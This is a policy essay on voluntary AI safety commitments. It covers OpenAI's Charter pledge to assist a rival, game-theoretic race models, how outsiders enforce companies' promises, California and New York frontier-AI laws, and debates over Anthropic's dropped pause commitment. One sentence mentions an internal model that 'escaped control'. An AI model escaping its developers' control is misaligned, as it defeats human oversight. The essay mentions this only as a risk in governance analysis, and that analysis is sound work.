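OpenAI has recently favoured industry-wide limits. In November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. A month earlier, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to a summary by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), these were an international regulator modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, a merger of the main labs, and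 a single company with enough of a lead to stop everybody else. Altman preferred the first and opposed the third, but said that OpenAI could not fall behind its rivals while it waited for everyone to agree. A company in either game could say this if it doubted that the others would slow down.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a much more unusual conditional commitment in its 2018 Charter, which addresses the danger that the last stage of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might leave no time for safety precautions. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger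 and leaves the details to agreements in each case.

Unlike most conditional commitments, this promise depends on a rival's success rather than its restraint. It could still reduce racing, because a leader whose nearest competitor was about to stop would have more time for testing. Askell and her colleagues cited it as an example of a step companies might take to avoid a harmful race.

OpenAI's Charter pledge to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it is hard to rely on as a signal, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival shared its values and was close enough to success. The typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, also suits a race with one clear leader. If several companies are only weeks apart, all of them may meet that condition at about the same time, and the Charter does not settle which should assist which.

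It is also unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside, because the new principles it issued in April 2026 did not mention doing so. But those principles did not withdraw the promise either, and the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in June. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made a looser statement, that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles changed. A competitor would be unwise to rely on OpenAI's commitment to assist a rival, especially after Altman's remarks to his staff in October.

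### What the formal models add

The two-company table lists payoffs without explaining where they come from. Other models are meant to explain this, as well as what happens when companies can watch one another.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also feel some "enmity" towards one another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not mind who wins.

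When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the risk to 60%. If rivals believed OpenAI's Charter promise, it would widen the lead by taking the leader's nearest competitor out of the race, and reduce enmity by showing that OpenAI could accept a rival's success.

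More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, the model gives a 50% risk with two teams and 80% with five. Information can increase the risk too. With two teams, it rises from 50% to 67% when each learns both teams' capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

This apparent case against openness assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk may grow as that gap widens. Each company's profits rise with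 its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh found that the outcome depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, the companies can only race. When it is high, it isn't stable for both to race in all circumstances, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these extremes, racing is stable, but so is pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety research can match.

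The middle range closely resembles the assurance game. In one example, a company with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing and 0.345 by racing, so it races. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the leader's restraint would begin a lasting period of safe development. For two companies that start level, the model values both slowing to that pace at 0.40, against 0.345 for both racing. In this range, a credible promise to match a rival's restraint could lead both companies to slow down instead of racing.

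Information makes cooperation easier in this model because companies can respond to what they see. If companies hide their newest models for a time before release, a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only if the delay is short enough. Information about a rival's progress is most useful when a company can answer cheating by speeding up, and most dangerous when it can respond only by cutting corners.

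In the model's low-risk range, the companies earn more when both race than when both pace themselves, so they have no dilemma for a promise to solve. But the model includes a disaster only as lost profit. The public could lose a great deal from a race that suits both companies, and coordination between them would not prevent it.

Neither model includes companies that sign a pledge and then ignore it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes them in a model population of 100 developers, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well. Safe development is slower and more expensive, but a developer that works unsafely may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast and the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers drift towards unsafe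 work even though they would do better if everyone worked safely.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement took effect only if both accepted. In the lower part of the range, the most successful developers offered to commit, worked safely with anyone who accepted, worked unsafely with anyone who refused, and punished partners who broke the agreement. Punishment slowed both the cheat and the developer that imposed it. When it slowed the punisher only a little, unsafe work became rare in much of the range. When it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers survived by signing the agreement and racing anyway. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

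In this model, signed commitments work only if somebody is willing and able to heavily penalize developers who break them. The model measures outcomes by the developers' own gains, so unsafe work counts as desirable when the risk is below 33%. People outside the race might reasonably dispute that.

### The race to the top

All the reasoning so far depends on what a company expects its rivals to do. The race to the top that Anthropic hoped to start does not depend on those expectations, because staff, customers or the public may reward a safety practice whether or not rivals adopt it.

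Amodei wrote in November 2026 that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done this, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He added that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

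Suppose a practice costs a company $1 million and attracts recruits worth $2 million. The company should adopt it without any promise from rivals, even if it expects them all to refuse. A public commitment helps mainly by advertising the practice, so that candidates can compare employers. But the same reasoning limits what the race to the top can achieve, because recruits worth $2 million don't justify a three-month delay that costs $50 million. The race to the top is much better suited to spreading testing and safety reports than long pauses.

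Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and rivals can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits cared about it.

Mowshowitz's larger objection was that Anthropic also has to race on capability, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei acknowledges that a company in the lead can do more to pull others towards better practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that a company that is not in the lead can still influence others this way, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for racing to the front to set an example. A company could copy its rivals' best safety practices and still build dangerous models faster because it is racing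 them.

### Rivals that do not want to slow

Karnofsky does not think commitments like Anthropic's should be judged as a way to coordinate the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that better coordination was not a key goal of such policies. He considers whether Anthropic, by dropping its commitment to pause, signalled that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He replies that the present situation doesn't fit that model, because some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would see a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

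This is also true of every player in a prisoner's dilemma, so the observation counts more heavily against the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies value joint restraint at 4 and a shared race at 2, so they would welcome an agreement enforced by someone else. A more pessimistic possibility is that a company values joint restraint at only 1, less than a shared race, because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or would be stuck in fourth place if everyone slowed. It would refuse even an enforceable agreement, so promises from its rivals would not persuade it to hold back.

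The harm one such company can do depends on how far behind it is. If the three leading companies paused together and the fourth was four months behind, they would have about four months for safety work before it caught up. To pause for longer, they would need its cooperation or a government able to compel it. Karnofsky's objection is therefore much stronger against a pause of years than against one of weeks.

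It is also an objection to promising a pause regardless of what others do. Karnofsky writes that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible, which leaves room for a conditional commitment. He wrote this in February 2026 and acknowledged that the situation could change. By September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all voiced support for pacing. This may show that more companies would now prefer to slow down together, but a company hoping to race while the others waited would also have had reason to voice support.

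## The third reason: giving outsiders a standard to hold the company to

A company that does not want to slow down may still publish a safety promise, because it wants good press or hopes to put off regulation. The promise can still have an effect, because it gives staff, customers and critics something specific to complain about if the company breaks it. Outside pressure can therefore work even on a company that never meant what it published, provided that the complaints have consequences for the company.

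### From promise to cost

Suppose a developer promises to publish its safety test results on the day it releases a model, then releases one without them. The company will suffer for this only if four conditions hold. The promise must be definite enough for people to agree that the company broke it. Somebody must be able to check, which in this case takes only a visit to the company's website. An audience must care, perhaps a hospital group that was about to buy the model or an engineer weighing a job offer. Finally, that audience must be able to respond in a way that the company's managers feel, such as by withholding a contract.

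If any link is missing, nothing happens to the company. The links also often depend on different people. A safety researcher may notice the missing results but have no power over the company, while the hospital group has some power but would never have looked. Journalists and campaigners matter largely because they pass information from people who notice a breach to people who can penalize the company for it.

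| Audience | What it can withhold or impose | Why it may not act |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and recruits | Their labour; inside knowledge of a breach | They own shares or fear for their jobs |
| Customers | Purchases and renewals | They want the new model soon |
| Investors | Capital, votes, lawsuits | An early launch may make them richer |
| Journalists | Publicity | The story is technical or no longer new |
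| Campaigners | Boycotts, formal complaints, lasting attention | They have little money and many targets |
| Legislators | Hearings and new laws | They move slowly and fear driving business away |
| Regulators | Investigations, orders and fines | The conduct may fall outside their powers |
| Courts | Damages and injunctions | Somebody with a right to sue must bring a case |

Staff are unusual in being able both to see a breach and to penalize the company for it. They know whether a test took place, and they can hurt the company by leaving, since a team of senior researchers is harder to replace than a customer.

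### Two wordings compared

Suppose the company had promised only that "we will invest in safety". That promise sets no amount, so a developer with thousands of employees could keep it by paying one of them to work on safety. It also sets no deadline, so the company could never be late. Outsiders cannot see the budget, and if they could, they would argue about which projects count. Customers and recruits may care about safety as much as before, but they would have no clear breach to react to.

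The wording of a promise can greatly change the expected harm to a company from breaking it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a public outcry would do the company 100 units of harm. With the promise to publish results on release day, there might be a 90% chance that people agree the company broke it, a 90% chance that somebody notices, and a 50% chance that a powerful audience reacts. The expected harm from a breach is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or about 40 units. With the promise to invest in safety, the first two chances might be 5% and 20%, and the expected harm falls to 0.5 units.

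Even the better promise would let the company publish one flattering test out of twenty, or call a launch to a million users a "preview". A tighter version would name the tests and commit the company to publishing the results before anyone outside it can use the model. That version still wouldn't cover a model that only the company's staff use, which could be dangerous if someone stole it or it escaped control.

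A precise promise is also not necessarily an important one. A company can report a danger on time and still release the model, as the White House pledges allowed. The public most wants to know whether the risk is "acceptable", but a promise to keep it so is very hard to check. Promises about dates and documents are the easiest to check, so campaigners who pursue only clear breaches may end up enforcing mainly those.

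### Why a company's own words are easier to campaign on

If campaigners demand a six-month delay that a developer never agreed to, the company can reply that the danger is speculative, that six months is arbitrary, or that the campaigners do not understand the technology. If the company itself promised the delay, it has already conceded that the step is reasonable and feasible. The campaigners then only have to show that it broke its promise, and the company has to explain why.

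A broken promise can also bring together people who disagree about AI. Someone who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown may still dislike being misled, and a journalist can report the breach without determining how dangerous the model is. Employees can raise it with a manager as a question about company policy, which is safer than saying they oppose the launch.

Activists used this method long before AI. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how activist networks gain power through information, symbols, leverage and accountability (The Society Pages, 2012). By accountability, they meant holding powerful bodies to principles those bodies have already endorsed. The drawback is that the target chooses the standard. Campaigners can make a company do what it promised, but if they want more, they have to argue for it on its merits.

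### Footholds in the law

A promise that nobody can enforce as a contract may still have legal consequences. In the United States these come from consumer law, securities law and, more recently, state laws written for AI developers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims about safety as material. Its examples of deception include failing to perform promised services. It generally does not act against obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. A promise to publish test results on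 release day is an express claim, but the FTC would have trouble showing that a promise as vague as one to invest in safety misled anyone.

Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that the White House pledges would help the FTC because the promised testing and reporting would produce documents it could use as evidence. Nonnecke also saw an advantage in voluntary disclosure, because companies could not claim that it compelled their speech. A court had accepted that objection when it struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, and a similar law for AI companies could face the same objection.

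Consumer law protects buyers, however, so it hardly applies to a promise about models that the company never sells. It also does little when a company honestly changes its mind. If the company meant its promise when it made it, and tells customers before they buy anything that it has dropped the promise, it is hard to say whom it deceived.

A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out that a publicly traded company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face claims under securities law that it misled its shareholders. In general, investors who sue for fraud must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. If a company breaks a safety promise, launches early and its share price rises, its shareholders have no loss to sue over. They are more likely to have a case if the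 company conceals the breach and the shares fall when it is revealed.

California has gone further with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which makes large developers answerable for their own safety frameworks. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new frontier model, so something close to the promise in the Tuesday example is now a legal duty for them. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

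The law also makes it easier to check whether a company keeps its promises, because it protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a responsible manager. Failing to follow the company's own framework counts as a violation, so these employees can report a broken promise without proving that it endangered anyone. This protection does not cover reports to journalists.

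The sanctions are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and only the attorney general can sue. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut those figures from $10 million and $30 million. The fine alone would not deter a developer that stands to gain hundreds of millions from an early launch. An official finding that the developer broke its word could do it much more damage, because customers, recruits and legislators would no longer have to rely on a critic's account.

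A company can also change its framework. Under the California law, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text appears to let it loosen a rule, launch a model the next day and publish both documents four weeks later. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that such commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly", but the law still lets a company abandon them openly.

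A promise that appears only in Anthropic's RSP, and not in its separate compliance framework, probably falls outside the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements is broader, since it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. So the state could more easily pursue Anthropic for making misleading statements about its RSP than for departing from the policy.

These footholds may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The duty of care would apply whether or not a company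 had promised anything, so outsiders would depend less on company promises.

### Vagueness, secrecy and short memories

The same laws that make a precise promise enforceable give companies a reason to write vague ones. Promising "we will complete these five tests" creates five ways to break the law, while "we will test appropriately" creates almost none. Legislators can limit this by saying what a framework must contain. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds and the security of its model weights, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Both let the company set its own thresholds. Critics can compare frameworks and embarrass the company whose framework is vaguest, but that takes more expertise than spotting a missed deadline.

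Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a company can mislead people without saying anything false. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes firms that disclose their relatively harmless environmental effects, which makes them look transparent while hiding their true performance. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) discusses a voluntary American programme for reporting greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, the participating electricity companies reported reductions while their total emissions rose. The rules let them report successful projects and leave out the rest. Companies that stayed out cut their emissions over the same period.

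An AI developer could do much the same by publishing the tests its model passed. California allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and it keeps their reports on the risks of internal models out of public records. There are good reasons for this. For example, a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous. But outsiders then need somebody they trust to read the full version. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says a developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

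Public attention also tends to fade. People may be angry about a broken promise in March and have forgotten it by June, and a company that expects this can wait. This is less of a problem for promises that fall due at every release, because each launch gives journalists a new occasion to check. Record-keeping helps too. California requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so an investigator can examine a launch long after the public has lost interest.

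### The penalty for promising more

A more awkward problem is that campaigners who hold companies to their own promises end up punishing the companies that make them. A developer that promises ten safeguards and delivers eight can be accused of hypocrisy, while one that promises nothing and delivers two has broken no promise, even though its models are probably more dangerous.

Lyon and Maxwell found this pattern in environmental campaigns. The oil company BP spoke often about its efforts against global warming, and activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it a mock award for "Best Greenwash". Exxon, long among the loudest sceptics about climate change, got less of their attention. Many managers elsewhere told a researcher that they avoided publicising their good works because people might see them as self-serving.

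Lyon and Maxwell's model shows which companies are most likely to fall silent under pressure from activists. A company has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. Its manager may or may not learn the results, and can disclose what he knows or keep quiet, but cannot lie. Activists may investigate a company that announces a success, and punish it if it has hidden a failure. Without activists, a manager who knows of one success and one failure would announce only the success. If the punishment is severe enough, he must choose between telling everything and saying nothing. For a company with a poor reputation, telling everything is attractive, because outsiders had expected two failures. A company with a good reputation would disappoint people who had expected two successes, so it does better to keep quiet and let them assume that its manager doesn't know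 the results. More pressure from activists therefore reduces greenwash but can silence some of the companies with the best prospects.

Fast-growing AI developers may be less likely to go silent than this suggests. University of Michigan News' *Brownwashing*, on later research by Lyon, reports that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record. Developers that need recruits, capital and the goodwill of governments have similar reasons to promote their good conduct. They are more likely to respond to harsh criticism by promising less than by making no promises at all.

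Whether harsher criticism does more harm than good depends on how many promises companies still make when they expect it. Suppose a company gains 20 in recruits and goodwill from making a promise and loses 100 if it breaks it. If the company sees a 15% chance of falling short, its expected loss is 15, so it makes the promise. If critics become twice as harsh, the expected loss rises to 30 and the company doesn't make the promise.

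Suppose eight developers have made the promise, and it raises each one's chance of having its safeguards ready at launch by 20 percentage points. Each round of launches then includes, on average, 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 more models with their safeguards in place. Harsher criticism might raise the effect to 30 points for every company that still promises. If two companies drop out, the gain rises to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 models. If four drop out, it falls to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the critics have made the public less safe. The loss is smaller if the companies that drop out were never going to keep their word, and larger if they were careful companies that were honest about what might go wrong.

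Critics can reduce the damage by penalizing silence too. Lyon and Maxwell cite work by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which an audience gets a company to reveal everything by assuming the worst whenever it holds something back. In the example with the harsher critics, if the company would lose 15 in trust by saying nothing, it would promise again, since it expects to lose only 10 overall by promising. This works best when outsiders know that the company has the information. If a developer might not have tested its model, outsiders can infer little from its silence, so a legal duty to test also lets them infer more when a developer says nothing.

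Campaigners can also go easier on a company that admits it will miss a target than on one that hides it. The commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter complained that critics who dismiss each voluntary policy as meaningless make the next one harder to win support for inside a company. Williams and Freund judged it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. But a company that expects to be forgiven for dropping a promise has less reason to keep it.

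Requiring every large developer to publish at least a framework and test results deals with the problem more directly, because none can then escape scrutiny by saying nothing. California's legislators gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic supported the law partly because it would hold every covered model to a standard that several companies already claimed to meet.

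But a law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks still penalises those that promise more. Suppose one developer's framework requires ten tests and another's requires five, and each runs eight. Only the first has broken the law, although both did the same amount of testing. To remove that penalty, the law would have to set the minimum number of tests itself. If it required eight, both developers would comply, and the state could have the first disclose and explain its two missing tests instead of fining it. Customers and recruits could still hold that developer to all ten.

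## The case against binding promises

Some of the strongest critics of binding safety promises helped develop them. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and later led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's commitment to pause. He also has a personal stake. As he disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky 2023), he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage. His arguments therefore deserve careful checking, though people with no such interest also find several of them persuasive.

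### Rules written too early

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He says this because he thinks a rule that burdens a company heavily for little benefit ends up damaging safety, not because he values profits for their own sake. A firm commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it has correctly foreseen what it will need to do, but harder to do the right thing if it has guessed badly. Companies should therefore promise less when they can foresee less, and AI developers have foreseen rather little.

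Karnofsky's best example is security. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection for model weights, and the company concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it slow to smuggle out a file as large as a frontier model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from the many "unsexy" small improvements that would help against all sorts of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, in which case the company probably met it without the new limits.

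A bad rule also takes time from the people who care most about safety, because they often do the work it creates. Engineers who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. For example, a team that must run ten tests can choose ten easy ones. This is called "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. If a rule they think pointless blocks their launch, colleagues may also turn against safety work in general.

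These burdens would have grown at the next level of Anthropic's old policy, which most people took to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security impossible at present. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach that level's capability threshold within two years. To comply, the company would have had to pause, possibly for years, or offer its models only in very limited settings.

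Even Oliver Habryka, a harsh critic of Anthropic who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees with Karnofsky about this. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Habryka thought Anthropic should never have published the policy and was right to abandon it, but should still answer for breaking its word.

### The grey zone

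The early if-then commitments were based on the simple assumption that tests would reveal a danger, the company would stop, and everybody would see why. METR's escape clause, with its duty to warn the authorities, was based on a similar assumption.

Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous. As a model improves, its developer loses the ability to show that the risk is low before anyone can show that it is high, and perhaps long before. He calls the period in between the "grey zone". Anthropic was in this zone when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

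This is awkward for a commitment to pause, because the company has to stop when it enters the grey zone, while most legislators will act only once it has passed through it. In between, the company can tell them only that it cannot prove its model safe. Karnofsky expects that they would think it was crying wolf, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. If so, a later warning backed by better evidence might also be harder to believe.

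People who manage risk in other industries would draw the opposite conclusion. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) argues that a company that can't show its risks to be acceptable has already failed. American regulators require the designer of a nuclear reactor to show that the design meets a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. In its first policy, by contrast, Anthropic called one danger "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. By the nuclear standard, a company should stop when it is in the grey zone.

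The nuclear comparison depends on a regulator that holds every operator to the same limit. Karnofsky's case is about what one company should promise when governments lack the will to treat AI like nuclear power, and he accepts that his advice might change if they had it.

### Pressure on the risk assessment

An expensive commitment can also distort the judgement that triggers it, which is why the pressure Karnofsky felt under the old policy worried him.

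Small biases can distort a risk assessment even if nobody lies. An assessor decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model to reveal its abilities, what score counts as dangerous, how to read an inconclusive trial, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose the assessor slightly favours the convenient answer in each of these five decisions, and each time this lowers the estimated risk by a tenth. The final estimate would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, of what it should have been, so a risk of 10% would be reported as about 6%.

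Karnofsky's remedy is to remove the automatic consequence. Under version 3.0, Anthropic regularly reports on the risk from its models, whatever the level of risk, and he expects the company to be more honest when an unwelcome finding doesn't oblige it to stop.

The best reply is that discretion restores the temptation that the rule was meant to remove. A commenter called aysja, responding to Karnofsky's post, pointed out that the conflict between commercial success and safety will only grow as AI becomes more powerful. Anthropic can now describe a danger accurately and then release the model anyway. Karnofsky answered that feeling pressure doesn't prove that a company is badly governed, and that a stricter commitment isn't always a safer one. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a company with discretion would escape this temptation.

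If the problem is that an unwelcome finding would hurt the assessor, the company could also give the job to someone it wouldn't hurt. Karnofsky favours outside review but was reluctant to require it soon. A reviewer would speak with authority about secrets that Anthropic couldn't discuss in public, so the company would have little defence against an unreasonable verdict. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, since many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety world and could become important donors to organisations that might do the reviewing. These are good reasons to build up outside review carefully, but they don't make the company a better judge of itself.

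### What happens if the careful company slows alone

Anthropic gives a different reason for dropping its unilateral commitment. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

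The argument compares the probability of disaster if a careful AI company races with the probability if it slows down. As an invented example, suppose the company has one less careful rival, and the risk depends on which of them is ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If the careful company is ahead, the risk is 10% if it has been racing and 5% if it has taken its time. If the rival is ahead, the risk is 20%. The rival has a 30% chance of being ahead if the careful company races, and an 80% chance if the careful company slows down.

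- Racing: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%
- Slowing: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

With these figures, the careful company makes a disaster more likely by slowing down. Slowing down would reduce the risk only if the rival's chance of leading stayed below about 53%. Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumption | Risk if the careful company races | Risk if it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 13% | 17% |
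| The delay is short, so the rival leads only half the time | 13% | 12.5% |
| Racing makes the careful company less careful (16%, not 10%) | 17.2% | 17% |
| The rival takes more care once the pressure is off (14%, not 20%) | 13% | 12.2% |

Anthropic's argument relies on a careful company staying careful while it races. One objection in the replies to Karnofsky's post was that caution is a matter of what developers do, not a fixed quality that some of them have, so a company that goes as fast as a reckless rival is no longer being very cautious.

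The last row is harder to judge. A leader with nobody close behind may take more precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, and a pause might alarm governments into restraining every developer. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the launch wouldn't have the same effect. Karnofsky thinks a pause could have the opposite effect, because the company most likely to win a race is the most credible one to propose a draw. A developer that had already fallen behind would seem to want the race stopped because it was losing.

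The comparison also leaves out what happens after one company gets ahead. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, considered a pause by Western developers in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). If factories kept making AI chips during the pause, developers could catch up faster once it ended, and some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules. He called the overall effect on catastrophic risk ambiguous, and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

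### Every racer can say the same

The strength of the case for racing depends on the difference between 10% and 20%, which reflects the company's opinion of itself. simeon_c argued that no developer regards itself as the bad guy. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they need to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and the French developer Mistral would say they are preventing a few from controlling AI. For this reason simeon_c called METR's escape clause the "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitment it was attached to.

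If two companies each believe that they are the careful one, each calculates a 13% risk from racing and a 17% risk from slowing down, so both race. But suppose they are equally dangerous, and the risk is 20% whichever of them wins. Either company could then cut the risk to 17% by slowing down alone, and if both slowed down, it would be 5%. Each company increases the risk by racing, and its only mistake is overestimating its own carefulness.

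Some companies are more careful than others and shouldn't have to pretend otherwise, but they should be able to convince outsiders that they are. Mowshowitz feared that companies would almost always use their rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead when stopping would hurt them. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time despite serious harm to its own interests.

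Another commenter on Karnofsky's post compared a commitment to pause with nuclear deterrence. Retaliating once the missiles are in the air helps nobody, but a country that is certain to retaliate may never have to. Similarly, a promise to pause might have prevented the race if everyone had believed it, even though keeping it once the race is under way looks foolish. The timing is similar in the two cases, but the incentives differ, because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause gives a rival more customers. A promise to pause would deter only a rival that feared the race itself, and a developer could offer such a rival a conditional commitment at much less risk.

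### False reassurance

The objections so far are that a company might keep its promise and regret it. A more sceptical objection is that the company will break its promise, and that until then the promise does harm by making people think the problem is being dealt with.

Hermle and Leicht argued in 2024 that profit would override voluntary policies, whatever the developers intended. Frontier models cost so much to build that developers depend on investors and on the technology companies that supply their computing power. Those backers need a return, so a developer that might refuse to release a finished model is a poor investment, and they can take their money and computing power elsewhere. When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing power within days.

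Hermle and Leicht also doubted that public opinion would enforce such policies, because Meta had none at the time and didn't seem to have suffered for it. But Meta has since published a framework, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic's lead. Companies were evidently under some pressure to have a policy, though a company can adopt one without letting it delay anything.

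The charge of misleading people dates from 2023, when responsible scaling policies were new. simeon_c objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it implies, before any tests have been run, that scaling will continue. simeon_c also argued that legislators would struggle to tell an ambitious policy from a weak one, because the difference lay in technical details and nobody had quantified the risk. They would probably choose the weak one, which seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. simeon_c proposed calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a notice that governments shouldn't adopt them as public policy. METR accepted part of the criticism and, a month after publishing its proposal, revised the text to answer readers who feared that people would see such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

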